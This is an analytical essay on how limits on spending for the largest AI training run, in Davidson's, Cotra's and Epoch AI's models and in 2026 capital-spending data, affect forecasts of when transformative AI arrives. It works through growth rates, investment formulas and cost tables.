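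He looked at four kinds of evidence on how fast production could grow. The rates are continuous, so 22 percent means growth of about 25 percent over a year.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Weakness as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | Demand would be much higher after wake-up |
| Revenue of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker | 14–29% | One company can take customers and staff from rivals |
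| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | Chips have a much more complicated supply chain |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | Assumes that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one |

Davidson gave the industry's revenue the least weight, used his judgement to narrow the other three ranges, and averaged their midpoints to get annual growth of 22 percent. At that rate, production doubles about every three years. He would be surprised by a rate below 10 percent or above 40 percent.

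The largest run's share of the world's computation can grow faster, because that doesn't require new factories. By Davidson's rough estimate, it rose about tenfold every 18 months from 2012 to 2018. He expected engineering problems to slow this growth, especially the difficulty of spreading one job efficiently over more chips. His documents give inconsistent figures for the slower growth. The detailed discussion gives tenfold every two years, or threefold a year, but the totals use a rate of 75 percent, which is about twofold a year. The shorter summary gives "~3X per year" beside a rate of 72 percent, which is also about twofold. The twofold rate fits his other numbers better. He projects that effective compute will grow about fivefold a year at first, and his inputs give 4.5-fold with the twofold rate and 6.4-fold with the threefold rate.

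How long this phase lasts depends on how small the share is at the start. Drew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for Davidson that the world's dedicated graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or ten times that counting every phone and laptop processor. A tenth of those totals is 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Google's PaLM, the largest published run in July 2022, had used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest run had room to grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. Davidson expected most of that room to be used up by 2030, as spending on the largest run grew from about $10 million to $4 billion while the world's stock of computation grew only fivefold.

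Suppose wake-up comes in 2030, when a $4 billion run uses 1 percent of the world's computation. The world then spends $400 billion a year on computation. World output starts at $100 trillion and grows 3 percent a year. The other rates are Davidson's, including his slower rate for the run's share.

| Years after wake-up | World spending on computation | Share used by the largest run | Cost of the largest run | Share of GWP |
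|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 billion | 1% | $4 billion | 0.004% |
| 3 | $770 billion | 9.5% | $73 billion | 0.07% |
| 5 | $1.2 trillion | 10% | $120 billion | 0.10% |
| 10 | $3.6 trillion | 10% | $360 billion | 0.27% |
| 15 | $10.8 trillion | 10% | $1.1 trillion | 0.69% |
| 17 | $16.8 trillion | 10% | $1.7 trillion | 1.0% |

The cost of the largest run rises eighteenfold in three years and then grows about 25 percent a year. It takes nearly ten years to pass Cotra's cap and 17 to reach Davidson's. The example leaves out AI's own effect on economic growth and research, which speeds everything up. Still, it shows why the largest run in Davidson's simulations seldom reaches 1 percent of GWP before AI can do all cognitive work. The difference between his cap and Cotra's matters only if that AI is still about a decade away at wake-up. He attributes about two years of the gap between his forecast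 and Cotra's to faster growth in the share of output that can be spent on a run.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach allows spending to grow 34 to 91 percent a year. This is slower than in the first three years of Davidson's path, when the cost of the largest run grows about 2.6-fold a year, but faster than in the years after.

### The two shares against recent data

In Epoch AI's trends to November 2026, training computation was growing 5-fold a year and newly sold computing power 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of new chips was roughly doubling each year. That is close to Davidson's slower rate, although he expected it only after wake-up.

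Chip production has grown faster than Davidson assumed. If the performance per dollar of AI chips is still improving by about 49 percent a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, spending on new chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. Davidson's central rate is 1.25-fold, and the top of his range is about 1.5-fold. The comparison is a little unfair to him because AI chips can temporarily take factory capacity from other chips, which is why he set aside the growth of AI chip sales, then about 30 percent a year.

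A developer may find it hard to devote 10 percent of the world's computation to a single training run. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, or roughly 6 percent of that. At that ratio, a developer would need more computation than the whole world has to use 10 percent of the world's computation in one run. A developer that controlled a third of the world's chips would have to put 30 percent of its computing for the year into the run. It might do so if it was confident of producing transformative AI, but the chips would then be unavailable for experiments and customers. Davidson's model also sets aside up to 20 percent of the world's computation after wake-up for AI systems that do software research, twice as much as for the largest run.

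### Crox's report card

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's newer data. Astral Codex Ten applied the same comparison to Cotra and concluded that both forecasters had been "pretty close" on spending and on the price of computation. They had ignored the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 1.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

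Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, which found that by 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer FLOP to match the results of AlexNet, from 2012. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that nobody had yet achieved. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

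Davidson's forecast of spending growth has held up better than Cotra's. In the version of his model that Crox started from, spending on the largest run roughly doubled every year, not far below the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured. Cotra assumed growth of only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year after 2025. That rate was too low, but her forecast for 2026 was still too high because its starting point of $1 billion was too high.

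Astral Codex Ten also writes that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with an actual 10.7-fold. The 3.6 is probably a mistake, because the same article uses that figure for the growth of raw computation in Epoch AI's data. Davidson calculates that Cotra's inputs imply a continuous growth rate of 84 percent a year, which is 2.3-fold annually, and Crox puts Davidson's rate at about 2.5-fold. The forecasters' error was therefore larger than the article suggests. A ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 11 years at 2.3-fold a year and just under four at 10.7-fold.

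Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes, only one of which was to use Epoch AI's growth rates.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and worked forward from their training computation. He called this the more debatable change, and it moved the date further than the corrected growth rates did. The 2030 date in the retelling is his rounded average of a central scenario (2027 or 2028), an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035).

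To model the faster growth in training computation, Crox raised the growth rate of the largest run's share of chips. He left the assumptions about world spending on chips alone because he thought the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. Under Davidson's original settings, the share reaches its 10 percent ceiling around 2029, and the computation in the largest run then grows only about 25 percent a year, excluding gains in hardware.

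In Crox's scenarios, limits on funding gradually slow the growth of training computation. He thought spending could keep its pace until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need close to $1 trillion, about half for data centres to train its next model and half to serve customers. He considered such spending unlikely unless AI was very close to doing all cognitive work. In his central scenario, growth in training computation therefore slows from 4-fold a year to 3-fold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2030. He admits that the numbers are rough but thinks they fit announced plans such as OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

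A gradual slowdown is more realistic than a sudden stop, since lenders usually become cautious well before they refuse to lend. But modeling one requires a growth rate for every year, and Crox had little more evidence for those rates than Cotra had for her single percentage.

He also expected electricity to limit a training run before money did, at around 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a run with an amortised cost of around $40 billion, or 0.13 percent of US GDP. On these figures, power would stop training runs from growing when spending reached about an eighth of Cotra's cap. Crox notes that developers could get past that limit by spreading a run over several sites.

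### GATE: investing until it stops paying

Davidson lists the treatment of investment among his model's weaknesses. The model does not represent developers' incentives and instead relies on what he calls "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at wake-up. He has also acknowledged that AI companies might keep too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion.

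Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to fill that gap. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates a quantity instead of taking it as an input. Investment pays for the computation to train and run AI. More computation lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and higher output leaves more to invest. A single decision-maker, representing the whole economy, chooses how much output to consume and how much to invest.

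The return on investment can be very high if AI can replace workers. In ordinary growth models, an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that in most models an economy cannot accumulate labour. If chips can do workers' jobs, the economy can in effect build more workers, and returns fall much more slowly.

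GATE restrains investment through adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. A company that wants to double its data centres in a year has to pay more for builders, equipment and power than one that takes five years. A simple textbook version shows how returns and adjustment costs together determine the amount:

I ÷ K = (q − 1) ÷ φ

Here I is this year's investment, K is the existing stock of chips and data centres, q is the present value of what one more dollar of that stock will earn, and φ measures how fast costs rise with the speed of expansion. If q is 1, nobody expands the stock. The table assumes K is $1 trillion.

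| Value of an extra dollar of chips (q) | Investment with low adjustment costs (φ = 2) | Investment with high adjustment costs (φ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $250 billion | $50 billion |
| $3 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| $10 | $4.5 trillion | $900 billion |

The formula has no spending cap, but φ has much the same effect. It is hard to estimate because no industry has expanded as fast as these figures imply. A modeller who thinks the resulting investment is too high can raise φ until the amount looks reasonable, which is much like choosing a percentage of GDP.

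Epoch AI summarizes the results as trillion-dollar infrastructure investments, economic growth of 30 percent a year and full automation within decades. In a June 2025 article, Epoch AI says the model projects "truly vast amounts of AI investment", and takes this as a sign that the world could be underinvesting in AI by far more than it had thought.

Another possible explanation is that the model leaves out some reasons people invest less. Epoch AI therefore ran a second version that included positive externalities (benefits that go to others, such as rivals who copy a developer's methods), made investors uncertain, and made workers slower to move to new jobs when AI takes over their old ones. But the article warns that each added bottleneck raises the question of whether the modellers are forcing the result they want.

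*GATE*'s investment figure is also hard to compare with a cap on one training run, because it covers AI infrastructure for the whole world. A trillion dollars would be 0.8 percent of GWP in 2026. *GATE* divides computation between training and running AI, but a forecaster would still need to know how much of the training computation goes into one run. If the largest run used a tenth of what that trillion dollars bought, which is Davidson's maximum share, it would cost about 0.08 percent of GWP, less than a third of Cotra's cap.

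Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, found it hard to see what GATE added to Davidson's model and could not tell how much difference many of its components made. He also found that the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than his own median expectation for how fast AI would take off. A forecast with enormous investment can still be slower than others if it also assumes a high compute requirement or slow algorithmic progress.

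### The calculation Cotra had suggested

In 2020, Cotra suggested basing the limit on what a rational firm should invest, given the gains it could expect to keep. GATE takes a similar approach for the whole economy, but it has a single decision-maker who receives all the gains, so there is no need to estimate what one firm would keep.

A rough version for a single firm is easy to write down. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Suppose a developer's lead lasts three years, so that the model adds $30 trillion before rivals catch up. The most it would be worth spending is then

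$30 trillion × share of the gains that the developer keeps × chance that the project succeeds

| Share of the gains kept | 10% chance of success | 30% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 billion (0.09% of US GDP) | $90 billion (0.3%) | $270 billion (0.8%) |
| 5% | $150 billion (0.5%) | $450 billion (1.4%) | $1.35 trillion (4%) |
| 20% | $600 billion (1.8%) | $1.8 trillion (5.5%) | $5.4 trillion (17%) |

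These sums cover the whole project, and Cotra estimates that the final run would account for a tenth to a half of them. In the middle case, the run could cost 0.14 to 0.7 percent of US GDP. That is below her cap, but the other cases are up to 15 times higher or lower than the middle one. Existing evidence doesn't narrow this range much, because nobody knows how much of the gains a developer could keep once competitors had similar models, or how early it could tell that the next run would succeed.

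The calculation also assumes that the developer can raise the money. In theory, a firm with a 30 percent chance of earning $1.5 trillion should be able to raise up to $450 billion by borrowing or selling shares. In practice, lenders would lose everything 70 percent of the time, and shareholders would have to believe the company's own estimate of its chances. Cotra expected firms to underspend for this reason. This problem doesn't arise in GATE, because its decision-maker both saves the money and receives the return, so its result is closer to an estimate of what the world would gain from spending than to a forecast of what companies will spend.

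### Which limit to use

A fixed share is easy to inspect and change, but its main fault is that it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Cotra's cap is the same whether the largest models earn nothing or trillions of dollars a year, although investors would treat the two cases very differently. A calculated limit corrects this, but the forecaster must assume a return that nobody has observed. An error in that return can be larger than any plausible error in a fixed percentage, as the range of 0.09 to 17 percent shows.

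For the next several years, Davidson's approach is the most useful of the three, because chip sales and the size of the largest runs can both be measured. A forecaster can correct the two shares every year, as Crox did with one of them. The approach works less well further ahead, when the forecast depends on the 10 percent ceilings, which are guesses, like Cotra's figure.

A forecaster could also combine the approaches, taking the lowest of several limits in each year:

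S(t) = min( what the expected return justifies, what investors will finance, what the available chips and power allow )

A return calculation like GATE's would give the first limit, and Davidson's shares and Crox's electricity estimate would give the third. None of these models derives the second limit, so a percentage of GDP is a rough stand-in for it. Market sentiment can change the second limit within months, while a percentage of GDP hardly changes in that time.

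Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes a similar view of what could slow AI down, but does not forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It argues that growth in computation and investment can probably continue until 2030. The most credible causes of a slowdown it gives are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

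## 2024 to 2026: Actual AI spending against the one-percent mark

AI companies now spend well over 1 percent of US GDP a year on chips and data centres, but no known training run has cost as much as 0.01 percent of US GDP. The table compares the two, using the IMF's October forecasts of 2026 GDP at market exchange rates, which are $32.6 trillion for the United States and $128.0 trillion for the world.

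| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending, worldwide | about $1 trillion | 3.1% | 0.78% |
| All capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | 0.57% |
| AI investment inside the United States | just under $600 billion | 1.8% | 0.47% |
| Amazon, the largest single spender | $220 billion | 0.67% | 0.17% |
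| OpenAI's whole computing bill | $50 billion | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Most expensive known training run, amortised | about $400 million | 0.0012% | 0.0003% |

Goldman Sachs estimated the worldwide and American investment totals. The company figures come from the companies' guidance to investors, which Fitzgerald (2026) compiled at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Poleg charts the estimated cost of the training run, which is ten times GPT-4's.

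The first three rows have passed 1 percent of US GDP, but nothing has passed 1 percent of GWP. In May Epoch AI put AI capital spending at almost 1 percent of GWP, but by the IMF's newer figures, 1 percent of GWP is $1.28 trillion. Spending could reach that level in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together that year, and if their share of the total stays the same, worldwide spending would be around $1.4 trillion.

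Amazon's figure overstates its AI spending because it includes warehouses and delivery. Its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion this year, nearly all of it on computing, so it may be the largest spender on AI. Whether the largest spender is Amazon or Alphabet, its AI spending is below 1 percent of US GDP.

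The figure for investment inside the United States depends heavily on the method. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put it at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter. The estimate, published by Epoch AI, comes mostly from national statistics and counts data-centre construction, networking equipment and company spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Spending grew quickly after the first quarter, which explains part of the gap with Goldman Sachs's estimate but probably not all of it. So it isn't certain that AI investment inside the United States has passed 1 percent, although investment by American companies clearly has.

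These percentages compare spending with the size of the economy. They don't mean that AI makes up 3 percent of American output. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that companies spent much of the money on imported goods, so the net contribution to GDP was smaller.

The estimate for the training run is the least reliable number in the table. The largest known run by computation is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, but Epoch's cost estimates cover only some models, and there is little public data on the closed models of the past two years. OpenAI's budget allows a rough check. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of this went to the final runs of models OpenAI released. That $500 million was about 7 percent of OpenAI's total spending on computation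 that year. The same share of $50 billion in 2026 would be $3.5 billion, spread over several models. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on one run, the run would cost only 0.011 percent of GDP, about a ninetieth of Cotra's cap.

### From capital spending to a single run

Cotra's cap would still hold even if AI capital spending were several times higher, because the money pays for equipment that many companies use for several years, mostly for work other than final training runs. One can estimate how large a run current spending could support.

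Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its computing investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centres. If the whole industry divides its money in the same way, it buys about $650 billion of hardware a year. Suppose it kept buying at that rate until purchases each year just replaced what wore out. A run that used every AI chip in the world for 100 days would then use up 100/365 of a year's purchases:

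$650 billion × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ $178 billion

That is 0.55 percent of US GDP, so at the 2026 rate of spending a 100-day run could not reach 1 percent even if one developer had all the chips. The real limit is lower, because the stock of hardware also reflects earlier years, when companies bought much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company with that share could put at most $18 billion to $27 billion of hardware use into a 100-day run, or 0.05 to 0.08 percent of GDP, and it would have to stop serving customers to do it.

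The calculation also works in reverse, starting from one percent of US GDP, which is $326 billion. If the developer writes off its hardware over two years, a 100-day run uses up 100/730 of the hardware's value, so the cluster has to be worth 7.3 times the cost of the run.

| Hardware life | Cluster for a 100-day run | Cluster for a 200-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
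| 4 years | $4.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 6 years | $7.1 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

The hardware also needs buildings and power connections. At Alphabet's ratio of hardware to data-centre spending, $2.4 trillion of hardware would require another $1.3 trillion of data centres, for a total of about 11 percent of annual US GDP.

The size of the cluster depends heavily on the assumed hardware life. Alphabet's accounts generally assume six years for servers, three times the assumption in the first row. The rental market gives the longer lives some support. If chips lost their value within two years, rents for existing ones should be falling quickly, but according to Epoch AI the hourly rental price of a graphics chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

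Hardware life has no effect on how much the developer must spend each year to keep the cluster going. A $2.4 trillion cluster that lasts two years and a $7.1 trillion cluster that lasts six both cost $1.2 trillion a year to replace, or 3.65 percent of GDP. This gives a simple way to turn a limit on yearly spending into a limit on one run:

cost of run = yearly project spending × share spent on hardware × (days of run ÷ 365)

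If a project's annual budget matched the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo (0.4 to 0.5 percent), and 80 percent of it went to hardware, a 100-day training run could cost 0.09 to 0.11 percent of GDP. At NASA's peak share of 0.8 percent, the run could cost 0.18 percent. As evidence about yearly spending, these precedents support a cap of roughly a tenth to a fifth of Cotra's one percent.

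One objection to a cap that low is that a developer could train for longer. A year-long run at NASA's scale would cost 0.64 percent of GDP, which is much closer to 1 percent, but the developer would risk finishing with outdated methods.

The more important objection is that private companies have already outspent the precedents as a share of GDP. Amazon's capital spending is 0.67 percent of GDP this year, above the peak of the Manhattan Project or of Apollo proper, and the industry's is about seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share. A data centre can earn money from thousands of customers before and after a training run, so its owner can justify spending much more. The yearly cost of the two megaprojects is therefore a poor ceiling on what companies will invest, and a single-run cap based on it is probably too low. The size of the error depends on what share of its chips a developer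 would be willing to take away from paying customers.

### A national project at the scale of Apollo

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the US government could organise if it spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks. In 2025, those shares were worth about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. First, they calculated that three years of spending at NASA's share of GDP would buy a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that the Manhattan Project's share would buy half that. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip from 2022, which together could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100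 days. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

Such a cluster would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought the government could secure that much, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government have its orders filled first. The generating equipment might cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips.

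The two methods agree because private companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as a project on NASA's scale. Their spending has since grown further. Goldman Sachs's figure for AI investment inside the United States in 2026 is about two and a half times the $244 billion, so a government spending at Apollo's rate would now increase the private sector's total by less than half. Its main contribution would be to put the chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computation and bring forward the trend in training runs by about a year.

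Their estimate is a best case for speed. They assume ample money and political support and leave out the higher chip prices that such a large buyer would cause. They also warn that a national project might come about during a war, for example over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to be able to supply all the hardware. Even without a war, engineers need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes before they can trust a training run a thousand times larger than the last.

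### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much higher spending in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. He extrapolated the growth of training clusters and projected that a single cluster in 2030 would cost more than $1 trillion and draw about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. He expected total AI investment to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027.

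He argued that revenue would grow fast enough to justify the next cluster. In his example, a third of Microsoft's roughly 350 million Office subscribers would pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, bringing in about $140 billion a year. The fee would be worth paying for a typical office worker if the AI saved a few hours a month. If revenue kept arriving on that scale, large technology companies could finance hundreds of billions of dollars from profits and borrowing. He also thought that governments would get involved once they understood the national security stakes.

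So far his spending forecast has been slightly too low, as investment has reached $1 trillion a year in 2026 instead of 2027. He expected the largest cluster in 2026 to draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data centre of the size he expected in about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he had calculated.

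A 100-day training run on Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would stay under Cotra's one-percent cap, because the cap applies to the cost of using the hardware for the run, not the price of buying it. If the whole trillion went on hardware with a two-year life, the run would cost $137 billion, or 0.42 percent of today's GDP. With a four-year life, it would cost half that.

His precedents were mostly investment booms. British investors, he wrote, put about 40 percent of a year's GDP into railways between 1841 and 1850. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Some governments borrowed more than a year's GDP during the world wars.

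The railway figure is consistent with the historical estimates. A total of 40 percent over ten years averages 4 percent a year, and economic historians put the peak, in 1847, at around 7 percent of national income. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) puts the telecoms peak at 1.2 percent of US GDP in 2000. Aschenbrenner's telecoms total, spread over six years, comes to roughly 1 percent of GDP at the time, so it is about right too. Slok also puts the peak of the American housing boom at 6.6 percent of GDP, in 2005.

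| Investment boom | Peak year | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% |
| US housing | 2005 | 6.6% |
| US telecoms and fibre | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Four largest AI spenders | 2026, still rising | 2.2% |

AI capital spending has already passed the telecoms boom and could triple before it matched the railways or housing.

These booms were spending by whole industries, so they are a poor guide to spending on one training run. If AI investment did reach 7 percent of US GDP a year and stayed there, with 65 percent of the money going to hardware, the formula above gives a cost of 1.25 percent of GDP for a 100-day run that used every chip. To reach Cotra's cap, a developer would have to use four-fifths of the world's AI chips at once.

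Comparisons of total cost can also be confusing because the US economy is much larger than it was in the 1960s. Fortune (2025) reported a Deutsche Bank forecast that the largest data-centre companies would spend $4 trillion on AI by 2030, ten times Apollo's cost after inflation. That is about 12 percent of one year's US GDP, while Apollo's full cost equalled about 3 percent of 1966 GDP. The AI build-out would therefore be about four times as large as Apollo as a share of GDP, which is the measure that matters for the cap.

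### Whether investors will keep paying

Companies could run short of money long before a training run costs 1 percent of GDP. The clearest sign is the fall in their free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Investment was the main cause of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall, though a European fine and stocks of chips it was preparing to sell also contributed.

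A company in that position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to spend more. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October, according to *Hyperscalers Stack*, a page from the newsletter Second Order by TKN. Borrowing was already heavy in 2025, when AI accounted for 30 percent of the net supply of dollar credit, according to one estimate quoted in Fortune.

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors want to know when the spending will begin to generate returns. Fortune quoted a Bank of America estimate that each dollar of capital spending from 2021 to 2024 was associated with about 42 cents of extra annual earnings, before interest, tax and depreciation, in the following year. If those earnings lasted, a dollar would pay for itself in about two years and five months, which is a good return if servers last six years but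 a loss if they last two. The estimate also attributes to new data centres growth that the companies might have had anyway, and it covers a period when they were spending at most about a third as much as they are now.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent on 5 November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

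OpenAI depends on investors more than the large technology companies do. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months before. A training run at Cotra's cap would cost six and a half years of that revenue. OpenAI would have to persuade lenders and shareholders to pay for nearly all of it, or find a partner with a much larger income.

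A shortage of money would not necessarily stop training runs from growing, however, because final runs take such a small part of a developer's budget that it could enlarge them by cutting other spending. If OpenAI's computing bill stayed at $50 billion and the share for a single final run rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, the run would cost $15 billion, more than four times as much, without any new funding. Pressure from investors would affect data-centre construction before it affected the size of the largest run.

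### Spending after the fall in shares

The companies had not cut back by the time of their October reports. The four largest spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. All early guidance for 2027 was for higher spending, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company could fund its plan. These reports came out before the worst of the share price fall, so they are weak evidence of how the companies will respond to it.

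Their contracts are stronger evidence. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations, although the payments run over many years. Commitments like these can keep construction going after investors lose enthusiasm. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending rose for two more years as companies built lines that investors had already agreed to fund.

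Demand for computation also remained strong. Amazon's cloud division was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN. The price of renting a graphics chip on a one-year contract had risen by about a third over the previous year, according to 张's *生存还是毁灭？*, an article on Deutsche Bank's research from around the time of the October sell-off. Prices would not have risen this way if buyers had too many chips. But many of the buyers are AI companies spending their investors' money, so some of this demand would disappear if the funding did.

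The national accounts also show growth through September. Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4 percent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of real GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because investment had been higher than it first estimated (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

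Forecasts for the next few years differ mainly over when spending will level off. Slok reports that analysts on average expect the largest data-centre companies to spend about 3 percent of US GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 percent in 2025. Spending would then level off at a share of GDP that the telecoms industry never reached. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers had already absorbed most of the world's AI chips, capital spending would have to more than double each year to keep their computation growing 4-fold a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

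On the analysts' path, computation would keep growing because chips improve and companies would add to their stock every year. But with capital spending at 3 percent of GDP, a developer that controlled a fifth of the world's AI chips and used all of them for a 100-day training run would spend only about 0.1 percent of GDP on it.

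## How far forecast dates move when the cap changes

Changing the cap moves most forecasts by a few years at most, and often has no effect. With inputs like Cotra's, a cap ten times higher brings transformative AI forward by no more than 3.5 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as they have recently, it brings the date forward by at most about 1.6 years. The shifts are small because hardware and algorithms keep improving after spending reaches the cap, so a developer with a lower cap can afford the same run a little later.

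### The formula

Growth rates are easy to combine when expressed as doublings per year, because they can be added. Let s be the doublings per year from trend growth in spending, r those from hardware and algorithms together, and g those from economic growth. Effective compute grows by r + s doublings a year until spending reaches the cap, and by r + g afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster raises the cap by a factor of k. If the developer can afford the requirement before the old cap binds, the date stays the same. If it can afford the requirement only long after both caps have started to bind, the higher cap lets it spend k times as much every year, which puts it log₂(k) doublings ahead of where the old cap would leave it. The date then moves earlier by log₂(k) ÷ (r + g) years, which is the most that a k-fold change in the cap can move it.

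Between these two cases the shift is smaller, because spending needs time to climb to the new cap. Let T be the arrival date under the old cap and B the date when that cap began to bind. By T, the spending trend has run ahead of the old cap by (s − g)(T − B) doublings. A developer with no cap at all would have covered that distance at r + s doublings a year, so it would have arrived (s − g)(T − B) ÷ (r + s) years earlier. A higher cap can't save more than removing the cap would. Therefore, when T is later than B,

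shift in years = the smaller of log₂(k) ÷ (r + g) and (s − g)(T − B) ÷ (r + s)

To find the delay from lowering a cap, treat the lower cap as the old one.

The first term no longer contains s, so once both caps bind, the speed at which spending reached them does not affect the date.

### A worked example with Cotra's inputs

In this example, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending on the largest run doubles every 2 years. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount of computation required every 2 years. US GDP is $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3 percent a year. In doublings per year, the growth rate of spending is s = 0.5, the combined rate of improvement in hardware prices and algorithms is r = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the growth rate of GDP is g = 0.043.

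Suppose the training requirement equals the compute that a 1 percent cap allows in 2050. The cap that year is $510 billion, which buys about 2 × 10³² FLOP. After 25 years of better algorithms, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10³⁶ FLOP with 2025 methods, which falls between the medians of Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon estimates.

| Cap | Year it starts to bind | Year the developer can afford the requirement |
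|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of US GDP | 2035.1 | 2053.5 |
| 0.4% of US GDP | 2039.4 | 2051.4 |
| 1% of US GDP | 2042.3 | 2050.0 |
| 1% of GWP at market rates | 2046.6 | 2047.9 |
| 10% of US GDP | after the requirement is met | 2047.5 |
| No cap | never | 2047.5 |

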